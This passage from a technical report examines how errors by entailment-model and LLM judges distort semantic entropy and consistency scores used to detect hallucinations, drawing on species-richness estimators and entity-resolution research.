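Groups of 6 and 4 contain no singletons, so the estimate is 2 meanings. If the judge wrongly splits one answer from the group of four, the groups become 6, 3 and 1, and the estimate rises to 3 × 10/9 ≈ 3.33. The false singleton counts once as a meaning and again as evidence of further meanings. A second false singleton, leaving groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, would raise the estimate to 5. A false match can lower the estimate by merging a real singleton into another group, which also removes evidence that the sample is incomplete.

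The Chao-Shen estimator applies the same idea to entropy. As Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, it combines the coverage estimate with an older method of weighting observations. It multiplies each share by C, which leaves room for unseen meanings. It then divides each group's term by the probability that a group with that share would appear at least once among n answers, so that the rare groups in the sample also stand in for similar ones that are missing:

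H = −Σ C·pᵢ ln(C·pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C·pᵢ)ⁿ]

Like the count, this estimate is more sensitive to a false singleton than the plug-in entropy is:

| Score | 10 answers in one group | One split off: 9, 1 | Groups of 6 and 4 | One split off: 6, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Good-Turing count | 1 | 2.22 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Plug-in entropy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Chao-Shen entropy | 0 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.06 |

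Both corrections also fail in extreme cases. If no group is a singleton, C is 1 and the Good-Turing count is just the number of groups. If every group is a singleton, C is 0 and neither formula is defined.

McCabe and colleagues propose a hybrid count to fix this, using a second estimate of the number of meanings, U_EigV. This estimate comes from the entailment model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no outputs and need not be a whole number. The hybrid count is the larger of U_EigV and the Good-Turing count, or U_EigV alone if every answer is a singleton. Dividing k by the hybrid count gives a new coverage, which replaces C in the Chao-Shen formula. Because the hybrid takes the larger of the two counts, it does not correct a Good-Turing count that false singletons have pushed too high.

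### A target made by the same judge

McCabe and colleagues tested the three entropy estimators on five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Nobody knows a model's true entropy over meanings, so they used the semantic entropy of 100 samples as the target and measured how close each estimator came with ten. These are the mean squared errors, averaged over the five models:

| Questions | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
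|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for every model on every set of questions. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) fell from about 1.3 nats to 0.9.

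However, the target also contains the judge's errors, because the same DeBERTa model grouped both the ten samples and the 100. McCabe and colleagues say that they took its groups as fixed. They justify using 100 samples by showing that each further batch of ten adds little information well before the total reaches 100. This shows that the judge's groups have stabilised, but they could still be wrong. On POTATO, the same model disagreed with a human annotator on about 15% of pairs.

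This could change which estimator looks best. Take again a judge that fails to match 5% of answers with anything, and a model that always gives the same answer, so that the true entropy is 0:

| Estimate | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Plug-in, 10 samples | 0.16 |
| Chao-Shen, 10 samples | 0.26 |
| Plug-in, 100 samples (the target) | 0.28 |

The plug-in and Chao-Shen estimates are both higher than the true entropy, and Chao-Shen is further from it because it correctly accounts for the additional false singletons the judge will produce. Compared with the target, though, the plug-in estimate seems too low and Chao-Shen seems nearly perfect.

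Unlike this one, the real target weights answers by the probability that the model gave them. This weighting probably reduces the influence of odd wordings only slightly, since McCabe and colleagues found that it gave nearly the same distributions on average as simple counting.

The error table therefore shows how well each estimator predicts what the same judge would find in 100 samples. Some of the improvement is surely real, because the plug-in errors are largest on BioASQ, where a model could easily give many different answers. But the table can't show how much of the rest comes from predicting false groups.

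On three POTATO questions, Google's Gemma-3-12B gave almost the same answer every time, and the judge found only two groups in 100 samples. Both groups happened to appear among the first ten samples, so the hybrid estimate was about ten times the target. The result would be the same whether the rarer group had a different meaning or only a different wording that the judge failed to match.

In a second test, which did not use the 100-sample target, McCabe and colleagues compared how well 11 scores separated right answers from wrong ones, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The hybrid entropy ranked fourth or fifth, ahead of the plug-in entropy. The Chao-Shen entropy and the Good-Turing count did not clearly beat the uncorrected scores, while U_EigV ranked among the top three. The hybrid's advantage in this test may therefore come more from the entailment probabilities than from the singletons.

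Simulations can show how well the corrections work when the groups are right. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) drew ten items at a time from 72 known distributions. Their estimator, also called SENECA, uses a value of the unseen probability that is consistent with both the sample and an estimate of how many categories are missing, so it doesn't rely on singletons alone. When the categories were equally common and outnumbered the samples, the typical error was 1.39 for plug-in entropy, 0.73 for Chao-Shen and 0.49 for SENECA.

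The gains were much smaller on real model answers. McCabe and Huang tested five models on six sets of questions, using an entailment model to group the answers. SENECA, Chao-Shen and three other corrected estimators all had a higher overall AUROC than plug-in entropy, but these five were within 0.00055 of one another. McCabe and Huang note that AUROC measures only the ranking, so a more accurate entropy may not improve it. Judge errors, which were absent from the simulation, may be another reason the gains were smaller.

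Better estimators can also reduce the number of answers needed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian method that matched the performance of other ways of measuring semantic entropy with 41% fewer generated answers on average. But with fewer answers, each judge error has a larger effect. If the judge wrongly separates one answer from a unanimous set, the plug-in entropy rises from 0 to 0.50 with five answers, compared with 0.325 with ten.

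### False species

Ecologists have the same problem when they count microbial species. They often identify species by sequencing DNA from a sample, and a misread sequence can look like a new species that appeared only once, called a singleton. Chiu and Chao report that singletons can make up more than 60% of the species in such a sample.

Chiu and Chao simulated drawing 2,000 to 10,000 sequences from communities of 2,000 species and turned 10% of the sequences into false singletons, which look like species seen only once. Without these errors, the number of singletons eventually fell as the sample grew, because the rare species turned up again, but with the errors it kept rising. The same check might work for a judge. If the number of singleton answers to a question keeps rising after a hundred or more answers, a likely cause is that the judge is failing to match different wordings of the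 same answer, although a question with very many possible answers would show a similar pattern for a while.

Chiu and Chao's remedy is to ignore the observed singletons and estimate their true number from the species seen two, three and four times (f₂, f₃ and f₄), which errors affect much less:

estimated f₁ = 2f₂²/(3f₃) + 2f₂·[f₂/(3f₃) − f₃/(4f₄)]

They applied it to viral DNA from pig faeces, where it cut the number of singletons from 8,025 to 2,831. The diversity estimates fell as well:

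| Estimate | Observed singletons | Corrected singletons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species | 62,057 | 10,261 | 6.0 |
| Shannon diversity (e to the power of the entropy) | 53,835 | 9,081 | 5.9 |
| Simpson diversity (1 divided by the agreement rate) | 27,801 | 6,404 | 4.3 |

The agreement rate is distorted least because a singleton adds no matching pairs and only makes the sample larger. The corrected figures are uncertain because the true number of species in the pig sample is unknown, and two other correction methods estimate it at 1,990 and 846,113.

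The formula is of little use for a single question with ten answers. It divides by f₃ and f₄, so it needs at least one group of three answers and one group of four, and only three of the 42 ways to divide ten answers into groups include both. Even in ecology, *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a study of insect diversity, adapted the method because it could give negative results when data were sparse.

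Deleting the singletons doesn't work either. Some DNA-processing programs do this by default. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024) warn in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used* that it makes estimators based on singletons meaningless. For a language model, it would also remove real minority answers, such as the single "Melbourne" in the Canberra example. Deng and colleagues suggest grouping sequences more coarsely, so that small reading errors no longer create new species. The equivalent for answers is a more lenient judge, which would produce fewer false singletons but more false matches.

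According to *Richness estimation in microbiome data obtained from denoising pipelines*, it is almost impossible to tell whether a singleton in DNA data is real. Singleton answers are easier to check because a person or a stronger model can read them, and a question with ten answers has at most ten singletons. However, rechecking only the singletons would correct some of the wrong splits but none of the wrong merges, so it would lower the average entropy even if the two kinds of error had previously cancelled out.

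## How pairwise errors spread when answers are grouped

The formula for observed agreement applies only to raw verdicts. The other scores require grouped answers, and most programs form the groups without having the judge compare every pair. They infer the missing verdicts from the ones they have, so one mistake by the judge can cause errors on several pairs.

### The standard algorithm

Kuhn and colleagues introduced the usual grouping rule together with semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues kept it. The program takes the answers one at a time:

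1. The first answer starts the first group.
2. The program compares the next answer with the first member of each existing group, starting with the oldest group.
3. If the judge finds that the two answers imply each other, the new answer joins that group.
4. If the new answer matches none of the first members, it starts a group of its own.

Each new answer is compared only with a group's first member, which represents the group. Farquhar and colleagues choose this representative arbitrarily and argue that one comparison per group is enough because sameness of meaning is transitive. This saves many comparisons when the model is consistent. Ten answers with the same meaning need nine comparisons instead of 45, although ten answers with different meanings still need all 45.

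The rule remains in use. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) applies it with a DeBERTa entailment model, and *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) applies a similar rule with embeddings, comparing each answer with one representative per group. Implementations can differ in whether they stop checking an answer against other groups once it matches one. Kuhn and colleagues' pseudocode has no instruction to stop, and neither does the version in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025). A program that followed either literally could put the same answer in two groups, and the shares would then add up to more than 1.

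### When the judge is not transitive

A judge's verdicts need not be transitive, and one published judging rule makes conflicts between verdicts likely. For claims taken from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test because their entailment model missed too many matches. Two answers count as the same if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this test, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", although those two dates contradict each other.

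Suppose a model answers "1998" four times, "1 October 1998" three times, and a date in March 1998 three times. If "1998" comes first, it becomes the representative, every other answer matches it, and the entropy is 0. If one of the full dates comes first, the four "1998" answers join its group and the other date forms a second group. This gives groups of seven and three, with an entropy of 0.61. In a random order, the model looks completely certain 40% of the time and fairly uncertain the other 60%, even though the ten answers and the verdicts on whether they match are the same.

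Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that groups can depend on the order in which answers are compared, but they report no noticeable problem in practice, since most of the cases they inspected were clear-cut. They also labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets, and the judge was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. But when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes the model's word choice more random, many answers turned into nonsense and the judge was right on only 61 of 100. Transitivity is presumably least reliable at that temperature too.

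Direct counts of transitivity failures come mostly from a different task, in which language models compare the quality of texts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found average violation rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for four judges of summaries, with the violations concentrated in a few documents. These averages may understate the problem for equivalence judges, which decide only whether two answers tie. Earlier work cited in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) attributes 85% to 90% of all violations to ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) separates out the violations in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A does not tie with C, which is the same pattern as the dates.

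### The cost of one missed match

A judge's errors do more damage when the program infers verdicts, even if the judge has no systematic weakness. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) calculates how much more for entity resolution, and one of the procedures it analyses is the same as the standard algorithm for semantic entropy.

Take m answers that all have the same meaning. A program that skips every comparison it can infer makes m − 1 comparisons, which connect the answers in a tree. For any two answers, there is one path of comparisons through the tree from one to the other. If exactly one comparison on that path is a missed match, the two answers end up in different groups. If the judge misses each match with a small probability δ, a pair joined by a path of length d is therefore separated with a probability of about dδ. Adding up all the pairs gives

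expected wrong pairs ≈ δ × (sum of the path lengths between all pairs)

When one of ten answers is the fixed representative, nine pairs include it and have a path length of 1. The other 36 pairs connect through it and have a path length of 2, so the path lengths sum to 9 + 72 = 81. A single missed match separates one answer from the other nine, so nine pairs are wrong.

Errors spread worse in a chain, where the program compares each answer only with the next and infers the rest. A missed match at the end of the chain still separates only one answer, but one in the middle separates five answers from the other five and makes 25 pairs wrong. The path lengths between all pairs of answers add up to 165.

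| Procedure for ten answers with one meaning | Comparisons without errors | Expected wrong pairs | With δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every pair and leave the verdicts ungrouped | 45 | 45δ | 2.25 |
| Compare with one fixed representative | 9 | about 81δ | 3.7 to 4.05 |
| Compare in a chain | 9 | about 165δ | 6.2 to 8.25 |

The ranges in the last column come from upper and lower bounds that Gui and Shen prove for any δ. With a fixed representative, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 produces groups with a sensitivity of only about 0.91 or 0.92. The judge makes fewer mistakes than it would on all 45 pairs because it makes fewer comparisons, but each mistake has a larger effect. The chance of at least one mistake in nine comparisons is 37%, and a single mistake gives a unanimous question an entropy above 0.

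Gui and Shen also prove that, when errors are rare and independent, a fixed representative is the best choice among procedures that skip comparisons whose results can be inferred. The advantage grows with the number of answers. In their simulation of 100 records of one entity with a 10% error rate, using a fixed representative wrongly separated 17.4% of pairs, while comparing pairs in random order wrongly separated 45.8%.

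False matches spread as well. Suppose five answers mean one thing and five mean another. The program compares each answer in the second group with the representative of the first, so there are five chances for a false match. If one occurs, the answer moves to the wrong group, where it is falsely paired with five answers and split from the four it belongs with, making nine wrong pairs in all. To first order, the expected number of wrong pairs is 45 times the false-match probability, compared with 25 times if the program judged every pair and did not group the answers.

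Published accuracies can include errors added by grouping. McCabe and colleagues measured a pairwise agreement of 0.85 for the entailment model on POTATO by comparing its finished groups with human groups. Some of the 15% of pairs that were wrong therefore probably resulted from mistakes on other pairs. With 100 answers per question, comparing answers with a fixed representative of each group can nearly double the error rate, so the judge's own error rate could have been closer to 8%.

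### Errors that come together

In calculating the expected effect of wrong verdicts, Gui and Shen assume that every verdict is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. This is unlikely to hold, because errors depend on how the answers are worded. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs that each combined a short correct answer, such as "It is Paris.", with a much longer one. The average score was 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same. A long answer among short ones with the same meaning is therefore likely to be judged different from many of them, and the effect on the grouping depends heavily on whether the long answer is the representative.

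Suppose ten answers have the same meaning, but one is worded oddly. The judge always matches the nine normal answers with each other but matches the odd one with each of them only half the time. If the odd answer comes second or later, the judge compares it only with the normal answer that represents the group. Half the time this wrongly separates it from the nine others, so the average is 4.5 wrong pairs. If the odd answer comes first, the normal answers that match it join its group and the others form a second group. The ten answers then tend to divide nearly evenly, and the average rises to 22.5 wrong pairs.

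Averaged over all positions, this gives 6.3 wrong pairs. The judge misses 10% of all matches here, so the formula for independent errors predicts 8.1, which is fairly close. However, the damage is concentrated in the one order in ten that puts the odd answer first. An answer so odd that it matches nothing does less harm as a representative, because the second answer then starts a new group that collects all the normal answers, leaving groups of nine and one.

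Errors are also correlated when the model repeats an answer word for word, because a judge that always gives the same output for the same input makes the same mistake on every copy. For example, if a group's representative is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the judge fails to match it with "Canberra", which the model gave five times, all five copies are left out of the group.

Gui and Shen saw how much the location of errors matters when they tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on citations of scientific papers. The model wrongly separated 6.6% of 62,423 pairs of citations that referred to the same paper. These are the numbers of wrong pairs in the final groups for each wrong verdict in the full set, averaged over the same 30 orders:

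| Order of comparisons | Errors where the model made them | Same errors scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed representative | 1.37 | 1.73 |
| Random order | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| Most similar pairs first | 0.85 | 3.48 |

Comparing the most similar pairs first tends to produce long chains, which are a disadvantage under the theory for independent errors. With the real errors, this method did best because the model rarely misjudged very similar citations. Only 2.2% of the verdicts the method relied on were wrong, compared with 8.4% when using a fixed representative. The same could well be true of answers, since nearly identical sentences are easy to match, but the experiment did not include answers.

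### Chains of false matches

Another way to form groups is to judge many pairs, link any two answers that the judge matches, and put all connected answers into one group. These groups are the connected components of the graph. Missed matches do little harm if the program judges all pairs, since an answer needs only one link to stay in its group. False matches are much more dangerous because a single false link is enough to merge two groups.

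*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with restaurant records. One record describes a Sakura Sushi in Portland, with its phone number and address, another a Sakura Sushi in Seattle. A third contains only the name. The matcher links the third record to each of the others, with scores of 0.91 and 0.88, because it has no details that could conflict with theirs. The program then merges the Portland and Seattle records without comparing them. The answer "1998" can link the two dates in the same way. The standard algorithm merges the dates only if "1998" comes first, but connected components merges them in any order.

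Pavani and colleagues used F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision over pairs, to measure the effect on six databases. Their baseline assigned records to central records rather than following chains of links.

| Database | Baseline | Connected components | Merging only after a further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Citations (Cora) | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
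| Geographic settlements | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| Publications (DBLP-Scholar) | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| Music recordings | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| Five million structured records | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Grouping by connected components improved the results on the citations, where the baseline had missed many true matches, but made them much worse on the two largest databases. Pavani and colleagues conclude that following chains of matches this way is safe when the baseline's precision is above 0.9. Their results don't fully support this, since the baseline had a precision of 0.994 on the settlements and the grouping still made the results worse.

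Even a sample of only ten answers can wrongly end up in one group. If five answers have one meaning and five have another, there are 25 pairs across the two groups. With a specificity of 0.98 and independent errors, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%. A single false match would merge the groups and make an evenly divided model look certain.

*HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in models that answer questions about images, links sampled answers that imply each other, merges each connected set into one group, and uses a contradiction filter to keep opposites apart. A second version, based on embeddings, tunes the similarity threshold to give the highest AUROC. This favors the groups that best predict whether an answer is right, which may not be the groups that best match the answers' meanings.

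### Groups that attract members

A language model could judge whether a new answer belongs in a group by reading the whole group rather than a single representative, but its standard for accepting answers may change as the group grows.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, using French procurement records with official company numbers as the ground truth. They showed a language model between one and 16 records of a company and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company, varying the number of records shown but keeping the new record the same. With 16 records instead of one, the false match rate for similarly named companies rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open models. It rose from 0.5% to 24.5% in Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0% to 22% in Claude Haiku 5.5. Han and colleagues call this effect profile accretion.

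The models also accepted more true matches. Sonnet 5 recognised 11% of them with one record and 71% with 16. But in the open models, the AUROC for telling true matches from false ones rose by only 0.05 to 0.08, so most of the change came from a greater tendency to answer yes. Four records produced most of the change. Repeating one record 16 times did not have this effect, which rules out prompt length as the main cause.

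One wrong record in a group also made Qwen2.5-32B more likely to accept another. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four genuine records with a record from a different company, the model accepted a second record from that other company 55.1% of the time, up from 30.8% when all four records were genuine.

For sampled answers, a bias like this would make large groups larger and raise the majority share. Se and Sp would also depend on group size, so no single pair of values could describe the judge. But the false match rate did not rise on Czech and Bulgarian records, where a full address was usually enough to identify the company. An answer like "Canberra" is also complete on its own, so accretion seems more likely with vague or partial answers. The standard algorithm avoids accretion by showing the judge only one member of each group.

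Asking a model to sort the whole list at once produced the opposite error. As Han and colleagues added records, the models more often left the new record out of its group, and both false matches and true matches fell. Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues found in *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) that this kind of grouping generally worked best with nine records from four entities, in roughly equal numbers, and that it improved when records of the same entity were next to each other. Ten sampled answers are about the right number, but when a model is consistent, all ten share one meaning rather than being spread across four.

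### Using all the verdicts

The most direct repair, called correlation clustering, is to judge all 45 pairs and choose the grouping that contradicts the fewest verdicts. If errors are independent and equally likely for every pair, this gives the most probable grouping. Finding the best grouping is hard for large sets of answers, but ten answers can be grouped in only 115,975 ways, so a program can check them all.

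Suppose the judge misses one match among ten answers with the same meaning. Keeping all ten together contradicts one verdict, and splitting off either of the two answers contradicts eight, so the mistake is outvoted. An answer is split off only if the judge misses at least five of its nine matches. With independent errors, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, the three rules compare as follows:

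| Grouping rule | Ten answers with one meaning: chance of a split | Five answers each with two meanings: chance that false matches change the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with first members | 37% | 10% |
| Judge all pairs, use connected components | under 0.01% | 40% |
| Judge all pairs, use correlation clustering | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

With the standard algorithm, a false match puts one answer in the wrong group, whereas with connected components it can merge two entire groups.

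These figures show the most that voting can achieve, because voting cancels only independent errors. For the ten dates, correlation clustering puts everything in one group. This contradicts the nine verdicts that separate October from March, while the next best grouping contradicts 12. The result no longer depends on the order of the answers, but two incompatible dates still share a group. A unanimous set of ten answers also needs 45 comparisons instead of nine, and the extra comparisons cost money if the judge is a large language model.

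In the last column of their table, Pavani and colleagues use a check that takes less computation. When a link suggests that two groups should merge, the program picks up to three members of each and compares them across the groups. A single rejection blocks the merge. This protects against false matches but causes more missed ones. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and nine independent comparisons, only 63% of correct merges would go through. The check also can't fully make up for a poor matcher, since results on the music database were still worse than without any merging.

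Some record-matching systems add fixed rules on top of the matcher. One rule blocks a match when both records contain an identifier, such as a phone number, and the two disagree. Another requires a higher score for records with few details. Similar rules could work for answers. A system could refuse to match two different full dates, and require stronger evidence before matching a vague answer such as "1998".

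A program can also look for conflicts without changing the groups. *TransClean* (2025) checks whether the matcher accepts every pair within each connected component. The check needs no human labels, and it would flag the date group because the judge rejects the nine pairs of October and March answers. It can't detect false matches that the judge makes consistently, such as matching every date in 1998 with every other.

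*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) describes a method that groups the answers once, then rechecks pairs with entailment scores near the threshold and moves answers if that makes the groups more coherent. This should help when the judge's score was borderline, but it doesn't correct mistakes where the score was far from the threshold.

### Pairs that never reach the judge

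All of these repairs work on verdicts, so they can't recover a match between two answers that the judge never compared. In databases, this is a familiar side effect of blocking. As Binette and Steorts explain, records in different blocks automatically count as non-matches. For example, a program that compares only people with the same recorded birth year will miss a match if the year was mistyped in one of the two records.

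The sensitivities of the two stages multiply. If a filter lets through 96% of the true matches and the judge recognises 95% of those, the overall sensitivity is

0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912

The losses can be larger. When Han and colleagues tested adding records one by one, they let the language model consider only the three groups with the most similar names. The correct group was among those three for 87.0% to 91.8% of the records that had one, so even a perfect judge could not have placed the rest correctly.

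Programs that group answers have several counterparts to blocking:

- **Exact-string grouping.** The program puts identical answers together before the judge sees anything. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy* starts this way. It loses no matches as long as different strings still go to the judge.
- **Embedding filters.** The program sends only pairs with similar embeddings to a slower judge. A short answer and a long explanation with the same meaning may never be compared. Some programs also use embeddings to accept very similar pairs without a second check, which risks false matches instead.
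- **Answer extraction.** The program reduces each answer to a short form first. Both answers in a pair have to survive this step. If extraction works for 98% of answers, independently, then 0.98² ≈ 96% of the true matches remain. In the exam test by Park and colleagues, the extraction rules found no number at all in about a quarter of the responses.
- **Truncation.** In some experiments, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* limits the two answers together to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cuts the longer one first. If the decisive words come late, the judge never reads them.

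An audit that samples from the judge's verdicts will miss these errors. In the example above, it would measure a sensitivity of 0.95 rather than the true 0.912, because the filter has already removed the pairs that account for the difference. With extraction or truncation, the auditor also has to read the original answers, because someone who sees only the shortened forms will agree with the judge that they differ.

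One way to estimate how many matches a filter missed is to add further filters and count the extra matches they find, as Pavani and colleagues did. On the music database, a single search index found 97.7% of the true matches and missed 67. A set of indexes with different settings recovered 11 of those. On the database of five million records, matching on exact identifiers recovered seven matches that the embedding search had missed. They could count the matches still missing only because they knew the true identities. Without that knowledge, the extra matches give a minimum for the number missed.

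Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can also estimate how many true matches two filters both miss. Suppose one filter finds 90 true matches, another finds 80, and 75 of these are the same. If the filters work independently, the estimated total is 90 × 80/75 = 96. Together they found 95, so they missed about one. In practice, two filters are likely to miss the same difficult paraphrases, which would make the estimate too low.

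Checking a random sample of the rejected pairs avoids that assumption but can require a lot of labelling. Suppose a filter passes 1,000 true matches and rejects 10,000 pairs. If a person checks 200 of the rejected pairs and finds no matches, the share of matches among all rejected pairs could still be about 1.5%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that limit, the filter would have missed 150 matches, and its sensitivity would be only 0.87.

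With ten answers per question, the auditor can more simply switch off the filter for a random sample of questions and judge all 45 pairs of answers for each question from their full text. A hundred questions would take 4,500 comparisons.

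## Which answers language-model judges get wrong

A judge's mistakes may be mostly in one direction, or fall mostly on certain kinds of answers, such as long ones. Such mistakes are less likely than random ones to cancel out over a large set of questions. Epidemiologists have the same concern about errors in linking medical records. Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, explain that the bias in a result depends on how often these errors occur and on how their rate varies with what the researchers are studying.

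### When errors become bias

In some studies, a link between two records only adds information, such as a child's reading score to go with a mathematics score, so a missed link leaves a gap in the data. In other studies, the link itself is used to determine the outcome. For example, researchers who look patients up in a register of deaths take a match to mean that the patient has died. A missed link makes a dead patient look alive, and a false link can make a living patient look dead, so the two errors shift the estimated death rate in opposite directions and can offset each other.

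The program uses only whether two answers match, so a missed match lowers the agreement rate and a false match raises it, just as missed and false links to a register of deaths lower and raise the death rate. These errors can cancel out in an average, as they can in the death rate, but the scores for individual questions stay wrong. Doidge and Harron also describe splitting, in which a missed link makes one person admitted to hospital twice count as two people, and merging, in which a false link makes two people admitted once each count as one. These errors can occur whenever researchers need the links to count people, just as a program needs the judge's verdicts to count meanings.

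Differential error, whose rate depends on something that also bears on the result, is usually more harmful than error at a constant rate. For a confidence score, the most important such variable is whether the model's answer is right. Suppose the true agreement rate averages 0.80 on questions the model gets right and 0.40 on questions it gets wrong, and the judge's specificity is always 0.98:

| Judge's sensitivity | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Gap |
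|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 on all questions | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 when right, 0.7 when wrong | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 when right, 0.9 when wrong | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

If the judge's error rates are the same for right and wrong answers, its errors narrow the gap between their consistency scores. Error rates that differ between the two can narrow the gap much more, or make it wider than it would be without errors, in which case the judge's mistakes make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

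*Anchor and Check* (2026) tests ways of checking a model's answers against other prompts and other models. When the researchers replaced string comparison with a small entailment model on two sets of short factual questions, the AUROC of every agreement-based method fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points, even though string comparison misses paraphrases. Models may vary their wording more when they are unsure. The string matcher would then miss more matches among wrong answers, which would lower their agreement scores and make them easier to detect. The entailment model's false matches could also explain the drop, but the researchers did not test how those affected each method.

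### Which way the errors lean

Part of a judge's error is random noise. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied models that score texts against lists of criteria. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, twice on 82 items, and it gave the same verdict both times on 71. Most of the items had more than two possible scores, so yes-or-no verdicts may be more stable. Taking the most common verdict from several runs reduces this noise but doesn't correct a consistent bias.

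Some audits can detect bias in only one direction because they check only one kind of verdict. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares answers that a model wrote with and without duplicate passages in its source material. A panel of language models rated each pair of answers as equivalent, slightly different or materially different, and it tended to report a material difference when only the phrasing had changed. A person then reviewed every pair that most of the panel had called materially different. This review could catch pairs wrongly called different, but not material differences that the panel had missed.

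The audit in *Anchor and Check* had the opposite limitation because it covered only pairs that the entailment model had merged. Of the 200 merges checked, 8% were clearly wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. A single judge could look too strict in one audit and too lenient in the other.

*Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) reports a check for both missed and false matches, though the judge it tested assessed whether answers were correct, not whether two answers meant the same. Two people labelled 60 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge rejected 10 of the 26 answers that the people accepted and accepted none of the 34 that they rejected. All ten errors involved paraphrases, alternative names or equivalent units. The judge clearly leaned toward missing matches, but the sample is so small that a false-match rate of up to about 10% would still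 be consistent with these results.

### Level of detail

Whether a judge is wrong to treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers depends on what the user wanted to know. Someone who asked for the year would want them treated as the same.

It is hard to specify in advance which answers should count as the same. *Calibrated?* (2026) examines how mentions of a patient's religion or sexual orientation affect a model's accuracy and confidence on medical questions. Under its grouping prompt, the judge should group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class and separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin are different drugs in the same class, the statins, so the judge could follow the prompt and either group or separate them. If five answers name one drug and five name the other, the entropy is 0 when the judge groups by class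 and 0.69 when it groups by drug.

The researchers acknowledge that several groupings can be valid and argue that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. But comparing confidence across questions also requires the judge to apply the same level of detail to each. If the judge grouped answers about statins by drug class and answers about antibiotics by individual drug, the model would look less sure about antibiotics even if it were equally consistent about both.

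Comparisons between groups of patients carry a similar risk. Suppose mentioning a patient's religion led the model to add advice that varied from answer to answer. The judge might then judge more of the answers to differ in meaning, and confidence would appear to fall even if the recommended drug stayed the same. The researchers left extensive checking by medical experts to later work, so it is hard to say how large this effect might be.

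Partial answers cause similar trouble. Asked which countries border Andorra, a model might answer "France", "Spain" or "France and Spain". The full answer implies each partial one, but neither partial answer implies the full one. A strict judge puts each answer in its own group, while a judge that accepts entailment in one direction matches the full answer with both partial ones. Lamb and colleagues studied only short answers that are clearly right or wrong, and they describe partly correct answers as still difficult, so their 94% accuracy is a poor guide to these cases.

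### Length, hedging and refusals

Longer answers can differ in more details. Suppose a model always names Canberra but adds each of three optional facts, such as the city's population, half the time. Two answers then contain the same facts only one time in eight. A judge that requires entailment in both directions would sort ten such answers into about six groups on average, even though all ten give the same capital.

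*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of groups, using Llama-3.1-8B's answers about given passages of text. The correlation could reflect judge error, but difficult questions may also draw answers that are both longer and more varied. Hoche and colleagues provide better evidence that length itself causes missed matches. In their test, entailment models gave low scores to pairs of one short and one long answer. A direct test would be to rewrite the same answer at several lengths and measure how sensitivity changes.

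Answer length can also distort comparisons between models. On five question sets, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini averaged 4.1 and 4.9 words per answer, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2. If the judge misses more matches among longer answers, the newer models will look less consistent than they are.

Hedged wording may have a similar effect. "The capital is probably Canberra" does not strictly imply "The capital is Canberra", so a strict judge could put them in different groups. If a model hedges more often when it is wrong, these missed matches would widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. The score might then predict errors better, but partly because it reflected hedging. One could measure how hedging affects the judge by adding a hedge to one of two identical answers and counting how often the verdict changes.

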